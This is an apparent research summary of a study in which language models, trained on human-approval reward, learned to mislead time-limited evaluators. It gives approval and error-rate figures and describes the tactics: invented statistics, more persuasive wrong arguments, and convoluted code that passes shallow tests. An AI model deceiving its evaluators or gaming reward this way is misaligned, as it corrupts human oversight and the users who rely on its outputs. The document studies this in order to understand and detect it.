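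Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. Correctness hardly improved, but the results changed as follows:

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Arena reward | Programming |
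|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before / after | 42.9% / 58.5% | 40.8% / 48.2% | 31.3% / 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before / after | 41.0% / 65.1% | 46.7% / 70.2% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of right and wrong outputs can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, people's judgements after training were less accurate than coin tosses. The figures also imply that people rejected more correct answers than before, which lowered approval by about 5 points and partly hid the rise in approvals of wrong ones.

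Wen and colleagues checked whether the evaluators had become careless. On the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, depending on the task and reward. The programming result, based on ten evaluators, was only just statistically significant.

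The trained models had learned to make mistakes that were hard to notice. The question-answering model cited invented statistics and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote more convoluted code, which led the students to rely on running tests instead of reading it. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards they could pass all three to five.

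A control experiment suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. When the researchers trained models on correctness instead, the models did improve at the tasks, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The experiment used small models and strict time limits, and it didn't vary the evaluators' skill or time, so these error rates may not apply elsewhere. More time would probably help evaluators, but developers who spot-check a few outputs may well spend less than three minutes on each.

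The researchers also tried to use the model's internal activations to detect wrong programs. Their method did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

A full set of tests exposed the programming model's errors. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. If Wen and colleagues had used all the tests in training, they would have needed other tests, or a careful reader, to find any errors those tests missed.
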